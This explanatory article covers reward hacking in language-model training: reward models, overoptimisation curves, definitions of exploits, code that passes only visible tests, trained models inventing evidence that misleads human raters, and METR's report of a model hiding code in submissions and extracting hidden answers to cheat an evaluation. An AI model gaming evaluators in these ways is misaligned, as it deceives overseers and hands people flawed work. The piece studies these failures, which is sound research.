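# Proxy exploits: answers that score well with an evaluator while failing its purpose, and how they are found

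## How answers are scored and optimised

A proxy exploit is a kind of answer that an automatic evaluator scores highly even though it fails the evaluator's purpose. Developers of language models use automatic evaluators because judging qualities such as correctness or usefulness takes careful people, and training needs far more judgements than people can supply. The evaluator's output is the proxy score, and the quality it is meant to measure is the target. Raising the proxy score improves a model's answers as long as the score matches the target, but can make them worse where the two differ. Researchers call this problem reward hacking, specification gaming or overoptimisation, among other names. They often cite Goodhart's law, an adage from economics that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it.

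### From one prompt to a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave a language model with 1.2 billion parameters the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and drew up to 30,000 answers. One was the usual solution, a sponge, and others were about mussels, tornadoes and potholes. The answers vary because a language model assigns a probability to every possible text, one word or piece of a word at a time, and each draw can give a different answer. The reference model is the model before anyone optimises it against the evaluator, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$.

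A reference model has usually already been trained on examples of good answers. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, about 40 contractors wrote such examples, and the researchers trained GPT-3, a general text predictor, to imitate them (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that good answers are slow to write, and that for qualities like tone or harmlessness there may be no single correct one. Choosing between two answers is much easier than writing one.

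The next step is therefore to collect comparisons. The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. The comparison data covered about 33,000 prompts. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a different labeller would have reversed a fair number of the recorded preferences.

A reward model turns these comparisons into a scoring rule. Researchers typically take a language model, remove its final layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number, the score $r(x,y)$. To fit that number to the comparisons they need an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, on which the chance that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

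$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of 2 points means about 88%. Training then minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, in which $y_w$ is the answer the labeller chose and $y_l$ the one the labeller passed over:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

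For each pair, the current scores imply a probability for the choice the person made, and the penalty grows as this probability shrinks. The penalty is 0.69 for a tie, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 points, and 2.13 when the rejected answer leads by 2 points. Training changes the network's parameters until the average penalty stops falling.

The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so it does not determine their absolute level. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to the riddle leaves the loss unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states more generally that two reward functions imply the same preferences if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. A score of 0.9 on one prompt and 0.5 on another is therefore not evidence that the first answer is better, unless someone has calibrated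 the scores across prompts by other means.

The loss also constrains scores only through the pairs that labellers saw. For other answers the reward model extrapolates, and its mistakes can consistently favour one kind of answer. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports a bias towards length. Labellers made small edits to improve summaries of Reddit posts. When the edits made a summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model in the test scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

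A small reward model from Gao and colleagues made a cruder mistake on the riddle. It scored the sponge answer 0.23 and an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris 0.90. Read as Bradley–Terry scores, these imply that the tornado answer has a 66% chance of being preferred.

### Optimising for the score

The simplest way to use a reward model needs no further training. In best-of-n, one draws $n$ answers from the reference model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write down the probability that a given answer comes out on top. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers tie, then

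$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

The first term is the chance that none of the $n$ draws scores higher than $y$. The second subtracts the cases in which all of them score lower than $y$, because $y$ was not drawn in those cases.

The other route is to change the model itself, by reinforcement learning: the model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes the adjustments in small steps, was the standard algorithm in the early systems. Most of these systems did not maximise the score alone. They subtracted a charge for moving away from the reference model:

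$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The second quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the answers the new model gives, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The weight $\beta$ sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

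Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It stops the model from collapsing onto a single answer, and it keeps answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are somewhat reliable. The second reason assumes that reward models are less reliable on answers unlike their training data, which needs separate evidence.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive along with earlier work:

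$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this formula back into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

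So the optimal model takes each answer's reference probability and multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$. For two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt the constant drops out:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,a) - r(x,b)}{\beta}\right).$$

How often the optimal model gives an answer depends only on the answer's reference probability and its score, not on the target. The tornado outscores the sponge by 0.66, so its odds against the sponge rise whatever $\beta$ is, nearly fourfold at $\beta = 0.5$. An answer with a reference probability of exactly zero stays at zero however high its score. The same holds for best-of-n, which can only return answers drawn from the reference model. Real training only approximates this optimum, because PPO uses a finite sample of answers and a finite number of steps.

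### Judges and tests as evaluators

The same algebra applies when the score doesn't come from a reward model. Developers also use a second language model as a judge to grade the answer, or they run tests, such as checking that a program passes its unit tests or that a mathematical answer matches the known result. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) treat all three as functions that take a prompt and an answer and return a number, and they argue that each loses information about what people want. A reward model reduces many considerations to one number, and a judge has the blind spots of its underlying model.

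Tests check only what somebody thought to check, though their objective verdicts make them look safer. If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, the exact optimum weights every passing answer by the same factor, $\exp(1/\beta)$. The odds between a sound program and one that merely returns the expected outputs for the tested inputs therefore stay the same as in the reference model.

### What happens when people check

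In an early test of the limits of such optimisation, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarising models against an early version of their reward model. They varied the KL penalty so that some models moved much further from the reference model than others, and asked labellers to compare the results with summaries written by people. With light optimisation, the labellers liked the summaries better. With more, their approval fell while the reward model predicted further gains. For the most heavily optimised models, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

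Mapping that rise and fall in detail would take a vast number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a model in place of human labellers. They took the InstructGPT reward model, with 6 billion parameters, and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one, and set aside a tenth of these comparisons for validation. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest and optimised against those. Any answer could then be given both a proxy score and a gold score without human labour. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the proxies are deliberately smaller than the gold model to imitate the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture.

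The researchers measured optimisation by the distance $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ from the starting model. For best-of-n, they computed the divergence as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 6 at $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 at $n = 60{,}000$. Beirami and colleagues later proved that this common formula is only an upper bound. For a prompt with two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when every answer is so improbable that $n$ draws will hardly ever repeat one, which is generally true of long answers but not of short ones.

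Averaged over many prompts, the gold scores followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, fitted to the data, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. The gold score is set to zero at the starting model's average. Both gold-score curves rise and then fall, while the proxy score kept climbing. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, beyond which the selected answers would be worse on average than unselected ones. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly, reaching zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance.

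Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still fitted when they extended the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$. They have less confidence in the other curve near the origin, where its slope is infinite, and they found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

With larger reward models, the gold score fell later and less. Training the reward models on more comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 they did hardly better than chance. The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL distance from the starting model but did not improve the gold score, so it worked much like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings. KL distances are also not directly comparable between methods, because reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model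 than best-of-n did for the same gain.

Independent random noise in the proxy score cannot fully explain why the gold score fell. If the proxy score were the gold score plus such noise, with both normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score would raise the gold score by a fixed fraction of the rise in the proxy. The gold score would lag behind the proxy but never fall. Gao and colleagues expect that most of the decline comes from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where features that used to go with quality no longer do. Their experiment did not sort answers by how unusual they were, so it did not test this explanation directly.

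The smooth curves are averages, and a single prompt can look very different. These are the best-of-n winners for the riddle as Gao and colleagues report them:

| Answers drawn | Subject of the winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
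| 3,000 to 10,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The procedure guarantees that the proxy score never drops. The gold score rises and falls, and is highest for the final answer, the pothole. The gold model, which stands in for human judgement, also gets the riddle wrong, because it ranks the pothole above the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge more generally that their design measures the gap between a proxy and its gold model, but not any gap between the gold model and what people want.

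## When a high-scoring answer is an exploit

Good answers also score highly, so a high score alone does not make an answer an exploit, and neither does a wrong score. If a reward model scores every answer to a prompt 5 points too high, the order of the answers and the gaps between them are still correct, so optimisation favours the same answers as it would with correct scores.

Wang and colleagues define reward misspecification as an evaluator's failure to preserve the target's ranking of the answers. This definition fits the problem better than their "proxy gap", which is the target value of an answer minus its proxy score. Measured by the proxy gap, the 5 extra points would look like a serious fault.

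An exploit therefore involves at least two answers. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, count an attack on a reward model as successful if it produces two answers to the same prompt for which

$$r(x,y_1) > r(x,y_2) \quad\text{while}\quad r_{\text{gold}}(x,y_1) < r_{\text{gold}}(x,y_2).$$

Under the pairwise test, answer 1 is an exploit if the evaluator scores it higher than answer 2 but the gold score, which stands in for the target, favours answer 2. Adding a constant to all of the evaluator's scores, or to all of the gold scores, rightly leaves the result unchanged.

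The test has two weaknesses. Bukharin and colleagues found that two similar answers can pass it by chance, because their scores are so close that either may come out ahead. A reversed pair also doesn't show whether the evaluator overrated answer 1 or underrated an unusually good answer 2. In the second case, a model that learns to write answer 1 could still be improving on its usual answers.

For experiments with an artificial gold model, Bukharin and colleagues therefore add a stricter test, which compares a single answer with the reference model's usual answers to the same prompt:

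$$z\big(r(x,y_1)\big) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad z\big(r_{\text{gold}}(x,y_1)\big) < -1.96.$$

Here $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which a score lies above the reference average. The answer must score above average with the evaluator and far below average on the gold score. Bukharin and colleagues describe the second condition as falling in the bottom 5% of reference answers, but if the gold scores are normally distributed, only 2.5% of reference answers meet it.

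Whether an attack method appears to work can depend on the test. TextFooler, an older attack that replaces words with synonyms, succeeded on 18.8% of 128 test prompts by the pairwise test and on none by the strict one. Bukharin and colleagues also trained a model against the reward model for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. Its answers passed the pairwise test 7.6% of the time and the strict test 1.3% of the time. Many were still good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting. The paper's new attack, which trains a model to look for exploits, succeeded on every prompt by both tests.

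The strict test leaves out answers that are only somewhat worse than they should be, even if the evaluator reliably overrates them. It is also unlikely to count a failing that appears in most of the reference model's answers, because that failing already lowers the average. The test also needs gold scores on a scale, so Bukharin and colleagues used the pairwise test alone when human or language model judges only chose the better of two answers.

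A workable definition lies between the two tests. An exploit is an answer that the evaluator ranks above a better one because of an error that optimisation can use. Requiring that optimisation can use the error excludes chance reversals between near-identical answers, as well as reversals between answers that score so badly that optimisation discards both.

### Four answers to one question

Take an invented example, with the target measured from 0 to 10:

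| Answer | Proxy score | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 2.0 | 8 |
| Longer and more useful | 3.0 | 9 |
| Correct but padded | 3.2 | 7 |
| Confident, with an invented citation | 3.5 | 2 |

The short answer has the lowest proxy score, so it outranks no other answer and cannot be an exploit. The longer answer outranks only the short one and is better than it, so it is not an exploit either. Rewarding length ranks these two answers correctly.

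The padded answer outranks two better ones, so it is a mild exploit, with a loss of a point or two. The answer with the invented citation outranks all three others and is much worse than any of them, so it is an exploit on any reasonable reading.

The strict test also requires knowing how the reference model usually scores. Suppose its answers average 2.5 on the proxy and 7 on the target, with a standard deviation of 2 on the target. The padded answer is then exactly average on the target, so it does not count as an exploit. The answer with the invented citation does count, because it scores 2.5 standard deviations below average. If the standard deviation were 3, that answer would be only 1.67 standard deviations below average and would not count either.

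A fifth answer might be a terse one that an expert would admire, with a proxy score of 2.5 and a target value of 9.5. The longer, more useful answer has a higher proxy score but a target value of only 9, so the pairwise test now counts it as an exploit. That would be odd, because a model that moved from its usual 7 to this 9 would have improved. There are so many possible texts that almost any answer scores higher than some better one. A claim that an answer is an exploit should therefore say what the answer is worse than. The natural comparison is something the reference model ordinarily writes, and Bukharin and colleagues did this when they paired each TextFooler attack with the model's original answer.

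### One answer, a pattern and a whole model

People use "reward hacking" to describe a single bad answer, a recurring trick, or a model that has got worse. These are different claims and need different evidence.

The answer with the invented citation is a single exploit. If invented citations raise the score on many prompts, they are an exploit pattern. The one answer doesn't show this, because its score of 3.5 may come from its confident tone. To find out, one has to compare answers with and without the citation. Mild exploits can also matter when they form a pattern. One padded answer does little harm, but a model can pad every answer it gives, and the strict test might not flag any of them.

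For a whole model, the claim is that the average proxy score has risen while the average target score has fallen. A model can produce exploits without this happening. Suppose the reference model gives the short answer 90% of the time, the longer one 9%, the padded one 0.9% and the invented citation 0.1%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal model gives them 53%, 39%, 6% and 1.2% of the time. The invented citation becomes twelve times as common, but the average target score rises from 8.08 to 8.26 because the longer answer gains much more probability. If the reference model had given all four answers equally often, the invented citation would make up 51% of the optimal model's answers, and the average target score would fall from 6.5 to 4.9.

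Experiments show the same separation between proxy and true rewards. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulated environments with nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, even though the proxy and true rewards had a strong positive correlation in most of them. In one traffic simulation, the researchers rewarded high average speed instead of short commutes. Small models let a car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the others a little. Larger models stopped the car on the slip road, which raised the average speed but left its passengers stuck.

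In the Atari game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game score as the true reward. Larger models did better on both rewards, so there was no overall failure. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, so it survived without playing.

### When two reward functions cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, apply the pairwise idea to whole models. They work with policies, the rules by which a system chooses its actions. For a language model, the policy is its probabilities for possible answers. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average total reward of policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

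$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If no such pair exists, they are unhackable, and no improvement on one can ever be a loss on the other.

This is very hard to achieve. If the set contains all policies, including those that choose at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies identically. The result still holds for only the policies that come close to the best possible proxy reward, or only those that are nearly free of randomness. But for a finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, there is always a proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward, is not constant, and cannot be hacked.

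The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. A language model with a limit on answer length meets these assumptions if the state is the text so far, although a network of fixed size cannot represent every policy.

In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is unhackable if the robot must settle on a fixed set of rooms, but hackable if it can choose at random. Cleaning the attic and kitchen scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 2 to the owner. Cleaning the attic and bedroom 60% of the time, and otherwise doing nothing, averages 1.2 on both measures, so it scores higher on the proxy despite being worth less to the owner.

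Averages depend on the gaps between scores as well as their order. A model's target average can therefore fall as its proxy average rises, even when the evaluator ranks every answer correctly. Suppose a poor, a good and an excellent answer score 0, 1 and 10 on the proxy and 0, 9 and 10 on the target. A model that always gives the good answer averages 1 on the proxy and 9 on the target. A model that gives the poor and excellent answers equally often averages 5 on both.

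Best-of-n and the exact KL-penalised optimum both shift probability from lower-scoring to higher-scoring answers all the way up the ranking, so they do not make that particular move. If the target ranks the answers to a prompt in the same order as the evaluator, the target's average on that prompt cannot fall. So when either method lowers that average, the evaluator must have ranked at least one pair of answers in the wrong order. Ordinary training only approximates the optimum, and Skalse and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about the path training takes.

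That caution makes the definition strict, arguably too strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It treats a very good policy with a low proxy reward as being as much of a problem as a very bad policy with a high one, although training is unlikely to find the former, such as an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. The definition requires only that there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. Wang and colleagues summarise it more narrowly, as the case in which optimising the proxy lowers true performance. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned reward models are almost certainly hackable and that developers should check a trained model before deploying it, but they add that hackability is far from a guarantee that hacking will happen.

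### Code that passes only the visible tests

The pairwise test is hard to apply when answers are scored by software tests, because these produce ties. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts lists and scores it on two tests. One program sorts any list, and another contains the two expected outputs and prints them. Both score 1, so neither outranks the other.

The fake is still an exploit because it outscores programs that are more useful. A third program, for example, might sort every list correctly except the empty one, which is one of the two tests. It is far more useful than the fake but scores 0. Optimisation takes probability away from this nearly correct program and divides it between the sound program and the fake, in proportion to how often the reference model writes each. On problems that the model can rarely solve with a sound program, nearly all of the gain goes to fakes.

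In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter coding model on competition problems. The model received a reward of 1 for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, while the gold standard was passing all the tests, an average of 34 per problem. The researchers chose two tests to imitate human checking, since human evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The two-test reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

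Whether a high-scoring answer is an exploit depends on the exact target, as two programs from this experiment show. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the full tests, and its clear structure made the mistake easy to find. The trained model's program for the same problem was harder to read and passed only 26.8% of the full tests, but it passed every test the evaluator wrote. The evaluator ranked the two in the wrong order if the target is the share of full tests passed, but not if the target is a fully correct program, since both fail. One could also argue that a hidden error is worse than an obvious one, which would again make the second program an exploit.

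An answer can fall short of a broader standard without being an exploit. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied code changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. According to The Decoder, four people who maintain three of these projects reviewed 296 changes. METR estimates that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions. The tests therefore measure less than maintainers want. But METR notes that the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would, so a rejected change may just be unfinished. Calling it an exploit would require showing that the tests ranked it above something better.

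### Wrong answers that persuade people

In the other half of their study, Wen and colleagues tested whether training can produce answers that fool both people and the automatic evaluator. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model long passages, each with a question and two possible answers. The model had to choose an answer and argue for it. One version of the training used a reward model that imitated people's judgements of such arguments. Another used a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models.

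Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage as they did so. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers drew 250 questions for each task and didn't tell the evaluators which model had written each answer.

| Task and training reward | Change in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
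|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The last two columns compare the starting model and the trained model only on questions that both got wrong. Both reading models made up evidence, but the trained one did it more convincingly and argued more consistently for its choice. When Wen and colleagues used correctness as the training reward, the resulting models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards had made the models more misleading.

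These answers are exploits if the target is correctness. They would be successes if the target were a reader's approval after three minutes, but hardly anyone wants that approval for its own sake. Developers collect it because it usually indicates that an answer is right, so a hurried human judge is another evaluator with its own weaknesses.

The evidence that ordinary training produces such answers is weaker than the table suggests. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and report major bugs that made the setup unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. In the reading task, the passages were cut so short that most examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. Training on those examples can teach a model to sound right, but not to answer correctly. Chandna et al. corrected and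 reran one experiment, the reading task with the general reward model, and found no support for the original conclusion.

The LessWrong version of the critique adds that it does not dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. The objection does not change how single answers are judged, since a wrong argument that persuades a careful reader is still an exploit. It does undermine the claim that standard training, properly set up, would have made the model more misleading.

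### Features on which people disagree

A third hard case is an answer that some people like and others don't, with defensible reasons on both sides. If one reader wants a blunt verdict and another wants the considerations laid out, a reward model that favours bluntness will rank some answers above ones the second reader prefers. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so any reward model trained on such data must go against somebody's judgement on many pairs.

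Pan and colleagues distinguish between kinds of flawed reward. A misweighted proxy includes the same considerations as the true reward but weights them differently. Other proxies measure the wrong thing, such as average speed instead of commuting time, or measure the right one in only part of the system. As models grew larger, the true reward fell for one of the four misweighted proxies and for four of the other five. Nine hand-built cases are too few to establish a general rule, but misweighting seems less dangerous than the other flaws.

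A sensible rule is to call an answer an exploit only if it is worse on every weighting that informed people would defend. The invented citation qualifies, since nobody who values accuracy at all would choose it over the short correct answer. The padded answer is harder to classify. Few readers would defend extra sentences that only repeat the point, but some would welcome sentences that explain background. When the padding explains background, it is more accurate to say that the evaluator's score reflects the preferences of one group of readers than to call the answer an exploit.

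People can also disagree about what the target should include. One of Pan and colleagues' environments simulates a government's response to COVID. The proxy covers public health and the economy, and the true reward also includes the political damage from restrictions. The larger model imposed restrictions early, before many signs of infection were visible, and so kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because early restrictions are unpopular, but someone who thinks a health authority should ignore its popularity could call it good policy.

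### Whose judgement fixes the target

Whether an answer is an exploit therefore depends on a target that someone must choose and measure. One objection is that any measurement of the target, including a gold score, also comes from an evaluator that can be wrong.

Bukharin and colleagues' results show that the choice of judge matters in practice. They attacked the reward model Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and asked different judges whether the attacks had worked. By the pairwise test, the success rate was 83% according to four human annotators, but 71% and only 24% according to the language models DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, respectively. The human figure is based on about 50 comparisons and the other two on 128 prompts, but sampling error cannot explain a gap that large.

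Bukharin and colleagues suggest that language models used as judges may understate the success rate because the same attacks work on them. This cannot be the whole explanation, because these judges can also overstate the rate. When TextFooler attacked a different reward model, people counted about 20% of the attacks as successful, while DeepSeek-R1 counted 56%.

The same Nemotron model served as the gold standard in the experiments with the strict test. The perfect score on that test therefore relies on an evaluator that the same type of attack could usually fool, according to the human annotators. The result still has some value because the attack targeted a smaller reward model, and nobody was optimising against the gold model's own mistakes.

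This independence answers much of the objection. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat a score as evidence for an inference about a target, and argue that optimisation exposes a mismatch between a proxy and an independently measured target. For this, a gold score must be more accurate than the proxy on the answers in question and must not share its errors, but it can still be fallible. In the reading task, for example, Wen and colleagues took the correct answers from three to five people with no time limit and used them to check people who had three minutes.

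More careful measurement can settle whether a citation exists or a program works, but not whether political cost should count or whether working code that is hard to maintain is good enough. Those are choices about the target, and they belong to whoever the work is for, whether that is the maintainers of the project being changed or the person who set the task. An exploit claim can be tested only if it names the target, who chose it, and the gold score that stands in for it.

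### How three ways of counting changed one result

METR (2026) encountered this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

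| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | METR gives none |

The model's behaviour is identical in all three rows. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, both from the rival developer Anthropic. The highest figure is nearly seven working weeks.

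Counting cheating as success makes passing the automatic tests the target, which is hard to defend when the aim is to measure ability at the intended task. Counting it as failure keeps the focus on the intended task but may understate what the model can do, because a model may cheat on a task it could have solved honestly. Leaving the attempts out avoids both assumptions but removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. The 11.3-hour and 71-hour figures also depend on METR's ability to detect cheating, since an undetected cheat counts as a success.

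METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR believes that the prompts in its test software and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so even the 11.3-hour figure may partly reflect how METR phrased its instructions.

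## Whether exploits are answers the original model rarely gives

Many methods for preventing or finding exploits assume that exploits are among the answers the reference model rarely gives. The KL penalty, for example, keeps a model close to the reference model, which protects against exploits only if the reference model rarely gives them.

The usual argument is that a reward model learns from comparisons between common kinds of answer, so it makes more mistakes on rare kinds. Optimisation raises the score, so it moves towards answers that the reward model overrates. If this is right, optimisation should end up among rare answers with undeserved scores.

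The premise about training applies only to reward models. Unit tests have no training data, and a language model acting as judge may never have been trained on graded comparisons, so the argument needs a different basis for these evaluators.

How often an optimised model gives an answer depends on the answer's probability under the original model as well as its score, so of two equally overrated answers, the more common one stays more common. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that, at the exact optimum, the effect of errors in the proxy grows exponentially as the penalty for departing from the original model gets weaker. An exploit's rarity therefore offers the least protection when optimisation is strongest.

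### What makes an answer rare

The exact text of any long answer has a tiny probability. Suppose a model writes 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), each with a probability of about a third. The probability of the whole text is then about $10^{-95}$. The model will never write it again, yet the answer may be ordinary. An equally ordinary answer of 400 tokens has a probability of about $10^{-191}$. Ranking answers by the probability of their exact text therefore partly ranks them by length.

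The probability of a kind of answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts of that kind, so it can be large even when each text is extremely unlikely. For example, half of a model's answers might open with a compliment. One can estimate the probability of a kind by sampling answers and counting how many belong to it. If none of 1,000 answers does, the probability is probably below 0.3%, but one cannot tell from the sample how far below. The result also depends on how narrowly one defines the kind. Answers with an invented citation are more common than those with an invented citation to a medical journal.

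An answer can be rare in the reward model's training data without being rare under the reference model, and vice versa. Suppose a reference model regularly answers questions in Welsh, but the reward model's training data contains no comparisons in Welsh. A KL penalty does nothing to keep the trained model away from Welsh answers, because they are common under the reference model. Conversely, long, formatted answers may be rare under a reference model that usually replies in one line, but common in the comparisons, which can include answers from other models.

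*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures how unusual an answer is by its position in a reward model's compressed internal representation, rather than by its text probability. Across 15 datasets and four language models, hacked answers stood out from the starting model's answers, while normal answers from trained models did not. This is good evidence that the exploits produced by heavy optimisation tend to be unusual. It doesn't show that most unusual answers are exploits, and comparing answers with the starting model's is unlikely to reveal a failing that the starting model's answers share.

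### Whether reward models err more on unfamiliar answers

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the link between unfamiliarity and error in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They define familiarity by the reward model's training data. Let $b(a \mid s)$ be the probability, in that data, that token $a$ immediately follows the text $s$. A token is supported if $b(a \mid s) > 0$, and an answer is unsupported if it contains any unsupported token.

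Nobody can estimate these probabilities by counting, because most long texts never recur. Dai and colleagues therefore kept the layer that predicts the next token when they turned a language model into a reward model, and trained that layer on the texts in the comparison data. A network never outputs a probability of exactly zero, so in practice they required a predicted probability above 0.0001.

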